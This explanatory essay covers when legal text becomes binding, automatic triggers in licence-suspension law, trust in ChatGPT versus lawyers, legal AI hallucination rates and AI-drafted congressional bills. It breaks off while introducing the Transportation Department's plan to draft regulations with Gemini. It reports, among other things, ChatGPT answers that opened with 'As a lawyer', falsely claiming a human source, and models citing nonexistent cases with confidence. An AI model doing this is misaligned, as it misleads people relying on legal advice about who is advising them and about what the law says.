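# When AI-written legal text is taken for law and technical triggers are taken for legal decisions

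## What makes a legal text binding, and what a trigger does

A legal text changes what people must do, may do or can claim. It has that power because an authorised body has adopted it, which means making the text its own by a vote, a signature or publication. An authorised body is a person or institution that the law or a contract empowers to do so. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting likely next words, now write clauses, bills and court orders that look like the work of trained drafters even when no one has adopted them. Many rules, contracts and programs also contain triggers. A trigger is a condition, such as a score passing a set value, that starts a consequence once the facts meet it.

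People assume a text has legal authority because it reads like law, and they treat a score or a match as a decision by someone entitled to make it. Both mistakes can happen without AI, and some of the most useful evidence about them comes from apartment leases and driving licences.

### An invented clause and a real one

Here is an invented clause, in the style an LLM might produce if someone asked it for a licensing rule:

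> Upon a score of 80 or more, the licence shall be suspended.

The text is short and grammatical, and it has the "shall" that readers expect of a statute. But nobody has adopted it, and it names no power under which anybody could. A driver cannot learn from it who calculates the score or what the calculation is based on. The passive "shall be suspended" does not identify who does the suspending, and there is no route of appeal.

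In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Illinois rules for suspending and revoking driving licences. The state legislature had passed a Driver Licensing Law that let the Illinois Secretary of State, the official in charge of licences, suspend or revoke them on any of 18 grounds. Another section let the Secretary make rules, and the Secretary used it to issue a table of penalty points, under which 20 to 44 points meant a suspension of up to two months and more than 110 meant revocation for at least a year. A further rule covered drivers with three suspensions within ten years. A driver who lost a licence under these rules could trace the loss to a statute and knew which official had acted. The law also required immediate written notice, a full hearing afterwards if the driver asked for one, and review by the courts.

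The style of the Illinois rules did not make them binding. The rule on repeat suspensions is badly drafted and, read literally, says that the *person* "shall be revoked", not the licence, yet it still bound Illinois drivers. If a clerk had typed the same table a week before the Secretary issued it, the clerk's copy would not have put any driver's licence at risk.

Adoption makes a text binding only within the adopting body's powers, so "who adopted it?" and "under what power?" are separate questions. Even if a landlord and a tenant both sign a lease, a clause in it can be void because a statute forbids it.

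### Why readers go by style

Readers usually can't tell from a text itself whether it has been adopted, so they go by how it sounds. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, by Martinez, Mollica and Gibson, examined how people without legal training write laws. According to MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style*, the researchers asked about 200 of them to write laws against crimes such as burglary and drunk driving, and then stories about the same crimes. Participants wrote the stories plainly, but in the laws they packed clauses into the middle of sentences, which linguists call centre-embedding and which makes text harder to follow. About 80 more people wrote laws and explanations of those laws for foreign visitors, and they too used centre-embedding in the laws but wrote the explanations plainly. The researchers favour the "magic spell hypothesis", which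 holds that convoluted syntax signals that a text has the power to change things, much as old-fashioned rhyme signals a spell.

Adams on Contract Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is* disputes the experiments, calling the study poorly designed and seriously misleading. But wherever legalese comes from, if people with no legal training can produce it on request, it is poor evidence of training and no evidence of legal power. Lawyers seem to know this, since in an earlier study by the group that ran the experiments, they rated plain-English contracts just as enforceable as traditional ones.

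Laypeople are in a worse position. In *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Furth-Matzkin (2019) asked 397 Massachusetts residents to imagine renting a flat in Boston and to sign one of three leases, identical except for one clause. One version acknowledged the landlord's liability for negligence, one disclaimed it, and one didn't mention it. Participants then read that the roof had leaked two months after they complained about it, ruining their television. Massachusetts law makes the landlord liable here and voids any clause to the contrary, so all three groups had the same rights. Yet 23% of those with the void disclaimer said they would bear the cost themselves without approaching the landlord, compared with 16% of those with the silent lease and 2% of those with the accurate clause.

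The gap between the void clause and no clause is only seven points, and the experiment measured stated intentions on an online platform. Among participants who were renting at the time, the gap was wider (20% against 9%). The experiment also varied what the clause provided, so it can't isolate the effect of legal style. It does show that a clause with no legal force can change what people plan to do about a right they have. In a follow-up experiment, reliable information about tenants' rights significantly reduced the effect. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* similarly found in experiments that laypeople, unlike people with legal training, expect a signed contract to bind even when the seller lied to get the signature.

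### How an LLM produces the style

An LLM is trained on an enormous body of human writing, including legal prose, until it assigns high probability to the words that come next in that writing. When someone asks it for a licensing rule, it calculates which words are likely to follow the request, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Upon a score of 80 or more, the licence", the words "shall be suspended" are a very likely continuation. Nothing in this process checks whether a legislature has given anyone the power to suspend licences on the basis of a score. Ascher writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that how true a text sounds is only loosely correlated with how accurate it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain part of this gap in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model cannot tell incorrect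 statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure produces errors, and most evaluations reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty.

Ascher allows that connecting a model to a database of statutes may improve its accuracy. But accuracy does not give a text legal authority, so even a model that never made a mistake about existing law would still be producing drafts.

This is also the best argument for letting LLMs draft legal text. If a text gets its force from adoption, it matters little who or what wrote the first version, so long as the authorised body understands what it is adopting. Ascher, a lawyer writing about US federal agencies, compares LLMs to junior attorneys and research assistants, whose work a manager must review carefully. He concludes from this comparison that an agency should generate no more machine text than its staff have time to evaluate.

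### From a score to a suspended licence

Suppose a legislature does adopt the invented clause, by the proper procedure and within its powers. Something still has to connect a number to a driver's loss of the right to drive. There are four steps:

1. The technical finding is a measurement, score, match or test result, before anyone has said what follows from it in law. A program gives a driver a score of 83.
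2. The threshold is the measured value that meets the trigger. Here it is 80, and 83 is above it.
3. The determination is the conclusion of an authorised body that the legal condition is or is not met. Someone with the power to do so concludes that the score belongs to this driver, that the program calculated it as the law requires, and that no exception applies.
4. The legal effect is the change in someone's rights or duties. The driver may no longer drive.

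Software can take part almost anywhere along this path. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists systems that help to find facts, systems that guide or make recommendations to a human decision-maker, and systems that make the decision. (Whether a given output counts as a "decision" at all is a question for which courts have their own tests.)

The invented clause goes straight from the threshold to the legal effect, with no determination in between, so it can be read in two opposite ways. On one reading, the licence lapses the moment the program returns 83. On the other, the score only allows an official to suspend the licence, which stays valid until then. If the police stop the driver two days after the score and a week before any letter arrives, the driver had no right to be on the road under the first reading but had done nothing wrong under the second. Improving the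 scoring program would not settle which reading is correct.

A legislature can settle whether a technical trigger has legal effect by making the consequence automatic. Germany has a general provision, section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (the federal act on administrative procedure), which allows a fully automated administrative act if a legal provision permits it and the matter involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Australia's approach is more piecemeal. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the Commonwealth's bills, advises that a system which itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances of primary legislation that give such authority, including one from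 2001 that lets the head of a department arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions.

An automatic trigger can be lawful if the law provides for it, and it can also be good administration. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) argue in *Germany* that automation frees officials to concentrate on unusual cases and on work that needs judgement and empathy. How far automation should go is still disputed. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported on two Australian bills that take opposite approaches. One would require assessment tools in aged care to "support, not replace" the judgement of human assessors, while the other would let computer systems make evaluative decisions about disability support.

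Another way to fill the gap is to name an official. In Great Britain, the *Road Traffic (New Drivers) Act 1995* does this for people who have recently passed their driving test. Under the heading *Revocation of licences and re-testing*, it says that the Secretary of State, a government minister, "must" revoke the licence of a driver who meets the conditions, by serving a notice on that driver. The trigger is six penalty points within two years. The Sentencing Council, which issues guidelines to criminal courts, describes the result as revocation "automatically by the Secretary of State". "Automatically" is a fair description because the minister has no choice about the outcome, but a person still acts, and the driver has a notice to point to. The Act also provides for restoring the licence in certain cases when the driver appeals against the conviction.

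If "must" became "may", the same official would have a real choice. The Illinois statute gave the Secretary such a choice, and the Secretary then used the points table to narrow it almost to nothing. Love, the Chicago truck driver in the case, lost his licence after a run of speeding convictions and objected that he had not been given a hearing first. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme, though it described such revocations as "largely automatic". Love had been able to contest each conviction in court and disputed none of them, so at a hearing beforehand he could only have asked for leniency. The Court also thought that fixed rules were fairer to drivers than an official's impression of whether someone had shown "disrespect" for the traffic laws. Two years later, in *Mackey v. Montrym*, the Court upheld a Massachusetts statute that made suspension mandatory and offered a hearing only afterwards.

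New Jersey's child-support law shows a limit of this reasoning. When a court issued a warrant against a parent for failing to pay support, the parent's driving licence was to be "suspended by operation of law", according to the statute as quoted in the New Jersey Law Journal's *Automatic Driver's License Suspension for Unpaid Child Support is Unfair* (2019). Some parents found out only when the police arrested them for driving. More than 99% of the suspensions under the scheme were automatic, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Kavadas et al. v. Martinez et al*. In December 2018 a state judge held that the automatic suspensions violated due process and ordered advance notice and a chance to be heard. The state responded by ending automatic suspensions for unpaid support, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kavadas v. Martinez*.

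New Jersey's constitution protects procedure more strongly than the federal one, which accounts for some of the difference between the two outcomes. The triggers also differed. The points in Illinois came from convictions, so a court had already examined the conduct that the rule punished. In New Jersey, a warrant for unpaid support did not establish whether the parent was refusing to pay or had no money, and the judge regarded a suspension as "erroneous" if the parent wasn't wilfully in default. An automatic trigger seems much easier to defend when someone has already determined the relevant facts, and when the trigger measures what is legally relevant.

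### When an official only signs

An official named to make a decision may not check the program's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would give a person's. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a formal definition that distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. In the licence example, an official makes an error of commission by suspending a driver because of the score of 83 when the file shows that the score belongs to someone else with the same name. An official makes an error of omission by overlooking a plainly dangerous driver because the program raised no alarm.

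Expertise gives only limited protection against the bias towards following AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so the figures don't carry over directly to a hospital, let alone a licensing office. The review also calls it plausible that the fluent language of LLMs makes the bias worse, but none of the studies it found had tested that directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* does report a randomised study in which physicians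 using an LLM showed the bias in their diagnoses. How far people trust machine-written legal text would have to be tested separately.

The British minister who must revoke a licence at six points can defer to the record with little harm, because there is almost nothing left to judge. Deference does a great deal of harm where the law gives an official a real choice. If that official signs whatever the program sends, the file will contain a determination in the official's name, but in practice the score will decide every case, and no legislature has agreed to that.

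## Experiments on who trusts machine-written legal text

The automation-bias experiments described above used mammograms and diagnoses. Two other studies used legal text, and their results at first seem to contradict each other. In one, members of the public were more willing to act on legal advice from ChatGPT than on advice from lawyers. In the other, lawyers and law students rated a document lower when it was labeled "AI-generated".

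### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. They prepared 18 short legal questions, six each on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts in a Reddit legal advice forum. In one, a landlord threatens to evict a tenant over a dog that the landlord had earlier allowed. In another, a neighbour who has repeatedly failed to get planning permission has hired a digger and seems about to knock down his house "accidentally". ChatGPT-4o answered all 18 questions. Three UK lawyers also answered them, each taking the questions in their own field, without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

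In the first experiment, 100 participants each read all 18 questions, nine with ChatGPT's answer and nine with a lawyer's. After each one they rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. All of them knew that some answers came from lawyers and some from an LLM, but only half saw a line above each answer naming its source. The second experiment repeated the hidden-source version with 78 new people. The average ratings were:

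| | ChatGPT's answers | Lawyers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, ChatGPT scored about half a point higher in the first experiment and a quarter of a point higher in the second, both statistically significant differences. The average gap was roughly half the standard deviation of participants' individual gaps in the first experiment (Cohen's *d*z = 0.55) and a third in the second (*d*z = 0.37). When the source was shown, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

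Participants were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice, with every average between 6.7 and 7.5, so it would be an overstatement to say that people trust ChatGPT more than lawyers. The evidence that naming the source changes the gap between the two is weak. The change is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change and no change, is only 1.58. A value of 1 would mean no evidence either way.

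In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed the source of each answer on a six-point scale from "definitely LLM" to "definitely lawyer". The researchers scored the guesses using AUC, which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Participants averaged 0.59, slightly better than guessing. This means that a typical participant, shown one answer of each kind, would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be from a lawyer about 59% of the time.

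### One document, two labels

Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, kept the text constant and changed only the label saying who wrote it. Without using AI, they wrote two one-page acknowledgements of debt, in which a tenant confirms owing rent. One was about 200 words and the other about 250. They drafted both to satisfy the Czech Civil Code and had an outside attorney help check that they were of comparable quality.

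Forty-two law students and 33 lawyers rated both documents from 1 to 5 for correctness and for language. For 39 of them, the short document had "AI-GENERATED DOCUMENT" in its header and footer and the long one had "HUMAN-CRAFTED DOCUMENT". The other 36 saw the labels swapped.

Documents labeled as human-written averaged 4.69 for correctness and those labeled as AI-written averaged 4.21, although the same documents carried both labels. For language, the averages were 4.55 and 3.97. Individually, 35 participants rated the "human" document as more correct, 7 rated the "AI" one as more correct, and 33 rated both the same. Participants generally preferred the longer document, but labeling it as AI-written could cancel that preference. When the long document had the human label, it scored 4.87 and the short one 4.0, and none of the 39 people in that group rated the short one higher. With the labels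 swapped, the two scored about the same. One participant complained that the last paragraph of the "AI" document seemed "artificial", while noting that it contained the same information as the other.

The sample is small, and the document is one of the simplest kinds of legal document. In both groups, the questions about the AI-labelled document came first, so question order may account for part of the gap. Law students seemed more affected by the label than practising lawyers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

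The participants' distrust was about workmanship. Nobody commented negatively on whether the documents met the legal requirements or would have the expected legal consequences, whichever label they carried. When asked about the future, 93% thought such documents could be fully automated. One participant rightly attributed the legal effect to the signature, writing that the document would have its legal consequences once someone had filled in the blanks and signed it.

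### How both results can hold

The laypeople in the hidden-source groups could judge only by the text, half of which a machine had written. The Czech participants never saw machine-written text and were reacting to a few words in the header. The British experiments therefore measured responses to ChatGPT's writing, while the Czech one measured responses to the idea that a machine had written something. A person could easily like ChatGPT's writing and still dislike that idea.

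The closest comparison is between the Czech participants and the 50 British ones who saw the source. Among those 50, the LLM label did not push ChatGPT's ratings below the lawyers'. ChatGPT's average was slightly higher than in the hidden-source group, and the lawyers' average was higher by a larger margin. The two groups were different people, so some of the difference may be chance. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that participants felt they ought to trust a lawyer and adjusted their ratings when they knew a lawyer had written the text.

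Lawyers probably penalised the label when laypeople did not partly because their tasks differed. A lawyer marking an acknowledgement of debt knows what a good one looks like and has opinions about phrasing, while a layperson with a digger at the end of the garden wants to be told what to do. The Czech survey also put the two labels side by side on two versions of one form, which invites a comparison between human and machine, whereas the British participants read only one answer to each question. Finding out how much each difference matters would take an experiment that gave both groups the same texts and labels.

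Neither study measured whether participants thought a text was binding. The British participants rated advice, which nobody expects to have legal force. Their willingness to act on it still matters, because people who act on a wrong statement of the law can lose a right even if no official takes it away. In Furth-Matzkin's experiment, some tenants were ready to give up a right in this way because of a void clause in their lease.

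### Whether the laypeople trusted too much

Being more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice is a mistake only if that advice is worse. Schneiders and colleagues did not evaluate the accuracy of any of the answers, a limitation they acknowledge and leave to future work. The Czech study did not measure accuracy either, but it controlled for it by using documents drafted to meet the legal requirements. The lawyers in that study gave identical text a lower mark for correctness, so their reaction is easier to call a misjudgement than the willingness to act on ChatGPT's advice.

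Some of the published British answers look worrying. When a homeowner asked about a council's refusal to permit a metal fence, ChatGPT advised complying to avoid fines. The lawyer answered that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission and that those rules don't restrict its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. Another question mentioned a "Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer worked out that this probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, while ChatGPT repeated the title as given and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. But a few examples can't show how the answers compare overall, which would require properly marking all 18 pairs.

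The experiments also don't show whether fluency or something else made ChatGPT's answers attractive, because they differed from the lawyers' answers in several ways at once. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against 170. They were also harder to read, averaging 72 against the lawyers' 57 on Lix, a readability formula in which higher scores mean harder text. The researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, which would fit the evidence that people associate convoluted sentences with legal power. The content differed as well, since lawyers tend to hedge and ChatGPT tends to sound sure.

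The paper mentions only in passing that three of ChatGPT's answers began with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". The researchers deleted these openings for the guessing experiment, but participants in the first two experiments read them. So some of the advice that did well when participants weren't told its source included a false claim about that source. It is unknown how much this contributed to the results.

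### How often legal answers are wrong

The most familiar error rates come from models that have since been replaced by much better ones. Dahl and colleagues' *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested chatbots on questions about US federal court cases, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the resulting hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, a weaker model.

Legal research companies responded to such errors with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a database for relevant cases and statutes and gives them to the LLM along with the question. In early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that this reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put over 200 legal queries to one LexisNexis tool and two Thomson Reuters tools, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers.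 They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the queries accurately. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool answered 42% accurately, and in one answer it described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

Retrieval helps less in law than one might hope because the passage that best matches the words of a question may come from the wrong court or the wrong decade. Lexis+ AI, for example, relied on an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. These figures describe the 2024 products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that they do not cover either company's newer assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé.

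Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reported results more favourable to AI. It compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, on a scale that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, about the same as the specialist products. If these results also held for ordinary people's questions, preferring ChatGPT's advice would be sensible.

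There are reasons to discount the results somewhat. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are all missing. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have cost them marks for completeness, and they did better on four of the ten question types, particularly those that required context and judgement. Still, the comparison is useful because some studies report error rates only for machines.

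Error rates also depend heavily on whether one counts answers or individual claims. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split answers into claims and checked each one against the evidence. They tested eight research systems on the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and on a national civil code. Their best system used GPT-5 with keyword search. On the GDPR questions, the evidence contradicted or did not support only 1.5% of its claims, but about 20% of its answers contained at least one such claim. On the civil code, 8% of its answers did. The weakest systems, built on a small open model, made errors in nearly half their answers. Keeping GPT-5 but replacing the keyword search with one that matches by meaning raised the share of faulty GDPR answers from 20% to 36%.

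Both ways of counting matter to anyone who checks the text. The best system made about 18 claims per GDPR answer, so a reader who checked five answers would go through about 90 claims to find one or two bad ones. The reader's attention could easily lapse long before then.

Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions that contained a false assumption, like the misnamed traffic law in the British experiment, though their main benchmark had only 13 such questions. Questions typical of legal experts generally produced fewer hallucinations than those typical of citizens or civil officers, so the people least able to spot errors may encounter more of them.

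In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer ChatGPT models cite cases more accurately. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were to cases that did not exist or whose name did not match the reference. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures are lower bounds, because they leave out real cases cited for something they never held. Newer models also put more citations into each document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

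AI-written legal text is less reliable on some kinds of law than on others. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the references to precedents in LLM answers were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the references to statutes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that models handled established Indian contract law well but made mistakes on newer statutory changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, with a rate of confident errors that peaked at 31.7%.

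In these evaluations, unchecked legal answers from the systems tested in 2025 and 2026 were often right, but they contained errors often enough that nobody should adopt one without reading it. The results can't be combined into a single error rate for legal AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of such evaluations, describes each as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks, in a field that changes faster than researchers publish.

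### Professionals as checkers

If machine drafts need checking, a lot depends on how well professionals check them. Court filings are not encouraging. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. The tracker counts only errors that somebody caught, and it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings were faulty. Some of these filings came from people without a lawyer, but others came from attorneys, several of whom told the court that they had lacked the time to check. (Judges have signed faulty orders too.)

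*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial on debt-collection cases. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant never responds, so a reviewer has to check the creditor's papers without anyone arguing the other side. Reviewers who used an AI assistant that highlighted passages and cited its sources were faster and more accurate. However, an average gain can hide losses in the cases that the assistant gets wrong, where automation bias would cause harm.

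The type of help seems to matter. The same paper summarises an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. One plausible reason is that highlights direct readers to the original document, which they may skip when they have a summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a related tool that shows reviewers what a summary of witness testimony left out and which of its claims lack support.

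AI can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using search tools. It caught 84.4% of the faulty citations, but its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines errors caught with false alarms, implies that more than half of its alarms were false. It reliably detected nonexistent cases but caught only 52.8% of wrong page references. A tool like this could help a law clerk catch the crudest fabrications, but someone would still have to read the cases.

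### Labels and warnings

A warning is useful if it makes readers more sceptical of bad text than of good text. Neither the British study nor the Czech one could test for this, because neither compared accurate documents with inaccurate ones. Their results are still discouraging, since the AI label led trained readers in the Czech study to mark down sound work and did not make lay readers in the British study any less willing to act.

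General disclaimers are probably even less effective than a label on each answer. When Schneiders and colleagues ran their experiments, ChatGPT displayed a notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. The researchers doubt that such notices help much, since people rarely read legal terms online. They are also sceptical of watermarks, hidden patterns that let software recognise machine-written text, because human readers can't see them.

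Specific information about legal rights looks more promising than a general warning that documents may contain errors. In Furth-Matzkin's lease experiments, telling tenants what their rights were weakened the effect of the void clause. Experience may help too. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. But the students were reporting their own behaviour, and careful students may be more likely to discover fabrications in the first place.

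Compulsory labels could also do harm. Harasta and colleagues point out that people who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to use an LLM, and worry that officials and judges might take their documents less seriously as a result. The experiment included no judges, but if they react as the Czech lawyers did, a tenant with a valid claim and a correct, AI-drafted complaint could start at a disadvantage because of the label.

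## Bills, regulations and policies drafted with AI

AI-written drafts have turned up at several stages of lawmaking. Lawyers for the US House of Representatives receive them before members introduce them as bills. The US Department of Transportation planned to have a chatbot write most of a regulation before the public saw any of it. South Africa's government had published a Cabinet-approved draft policy before it emerged that some of the policy's sources did not exist. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the sponsor of an ordinance revealed after it passed that ChatGPT had written it.

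### Bills that reach the House's lawyers

Nonpartisan lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn the ideas of members and committees into bill text. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-written drafts were straining the office. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office through work. A person who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend more time fixing an AI-drafted bill than they would writing one from scratch. Four congressional staff members involved in drafting said that AI use was becoming routine.

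The claim about time is one anonymous adviser's estimate, though headlines have since reported it as fact. To confirm it, someone would have to log the hours lawyers spend on both kinds of draft, but the errors officials described make it believable.

Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of a pot of money that could be a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion or a grant. Suppose a member of Congress wants to give households $1,000 towards a new boiler. A credit takes $1,000 off the tax a household owes. A deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income, which saves it $220 at a 22% tax rate. An exclusion means $1,000 received from someone else doesn't count as income, and a grant pays the money even to a household that owes no tax. An LLM can write a fluent bill for any of these, and a staff member who asked for "help with the cost of a boiler" may not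 notice which one it wrote.

Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* gives two more examples from the Politico report. Some drafts define "State" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Others cite earlier statutes incorrectly. A wrong citation is worse in a bill than in an essay because many bills consist largely of instructions to change existing law, such as striking a word or adding a paragraph. If the section number is wrong, the instruction changes the wrong law or can't be carried out.

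Repairing an AI-written draft is slow because the lawyer has to work backwards from the text to the policy. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how tax bills were written in the decades after the Second World War, when Ward Hussey was the House's main tax drafter. Members first discussed a proposal as a concept. Hussey then asked their staff about its aims, consequences and alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the statutory language. A lawyer who receives finished text has to ask the same kinds of questions, but must first work out where the text raises them, because a word such as "deduction" may be a deliberate choice or just what the model happened to produce.

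The staff member who sent the draft is the obvious person to ask, but may not know the answer. According to Politico's sources, staff who let AI write a proposal no longer have to learn the issue as deeply. Ascher's essay *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* proposes that officials should not use an LLM for a task when checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. If the adviser's estimate is right, many AI-drafted bills fail that test. But the office that sends the draft has little reason to stop, because it saves time and leaves the repairs to the lawyers.

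### How much of the strain comes from AI

The counsel's office was overloaded well before chatbots could write a bill. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress of 2015–16, 9,709 in that of 2021–22, which ended weeks after ChatGPT launched, and 10,564 in the next. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee that requests to his office rose 72% in the first 60 days of the new Congress, from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier to 5,623. He did not attribute the increase to AI. Bill introductions rose 39% over the same 60 days, so members were asking for many more drafts than they used.

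The office has responded by hiring, growing from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. The lawyers who know an area of law best must also train the newcomers in it. Burke said the workload left too little time for drafting sessions with congressional staff, the office's main way of teaching them to understand legislation. Staff who miss that teaching are presumably more likely to ask a chatbot and less able to judge its answer.

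TaxProf Blog describes AI drafting as part of a longer decline in how tax legislation is written. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax-writing committee stopped discussing proposals as concepts and began to require legislative language at the start. Committee staff shrank, and partisan staff did more of the work. On this account, generative AI may be the endpoint of a decades-long process in which legislative text is increasingly written before the policy is settled.

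One of Burke's remedies is a "formatting only" track for clients who want no legal advice. His office puts their text into the proper form for a bill without any legal review. This sensibly frees lawyers for people who want them, but it also means that a chatbot's text can come back looking like the office's own work when no lawyer there has considered what it would do. Anyone who relies on a bill's appearance, as readers did with the texts in the lease and label experiments, would have no way to tell.

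House rules leave most AI drafting unrestricted. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that House guidance forbids staff to use AI for "finalizing legislation", among other things, so a chatbot may help to write a bill if a person finishes it. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the House or the Senate disciplining anyone for breaking them. That summer, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill whose summary contained the words "Claude responded". A staff member had evidently pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading the first line. The garbled text was only in the summary and broke no House rule, but it went into the public record.

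### A tool that stops when it cannot find the text

The House already has software, the Comparative Print Suite, that catches some wrong references and shows how a bill would change current law. Engadget credits it to a working group in the counsel's office, but according to the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), the Clerk's staff lead the project with that office and outside contractors. The tool predates the current wave of AI drafts, since its developers demonstrated it at a conference in June 2021.

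*Comparative Print Project* (Mador-Haim, Hershowitz and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that applies amendments to the text of existing laws. For example, given an instruction to strike the words "and in line" from section 704 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and insert ", in line", the program picks out the citation and translates the instruction into commands in a small formal language to select the section, strike the old words and insert the new ones. It then retrieves the current text of the Act, carries out the commands and displays the result.

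The developers could write fixed rules for this because lawyers phrase amendments in a narrow vocabulary. They analysed 28,014 bills, going back to 2005, and found that 130 keywords covered 97% of the amending phrases. If the program cannot find the Act, the provision or the words to strike, or if an insertion has no stated position, it displays a message identifying the problem. An LLM given the same faulty instruction might well produce a fluent version of the amended section anyway.

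An error message can mean that the drafter made a mistake, that the database of current law has a gap, or that the program doesn't support that type of instruction. It is a technical finding, and a lawyer still has to work out what caused it.

The tool can stop an amendment to a section that does not exist, but Engadget goes too far in suggesting that it keeps hallucinations out of draft bills. It would place a deduction where the member wanted a credit, because a deduction fits the statute just as well. It could also let a wrong citation through if the cited section exists and the new paragraph can go at its end. All of the counsel's staff have the edition that compares a bill with current law, but as of July 2026 only a little over 400 other House staff had it, all of whom had first completed an online course.

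### Regulations in twenty minutes

A bill with a bad definition must still pass both chambers of Congress, but a federal agency can make binding rules itself under powers Congress gave it. In January 2026, ProPublica revealed that the Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to write such rules. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals.

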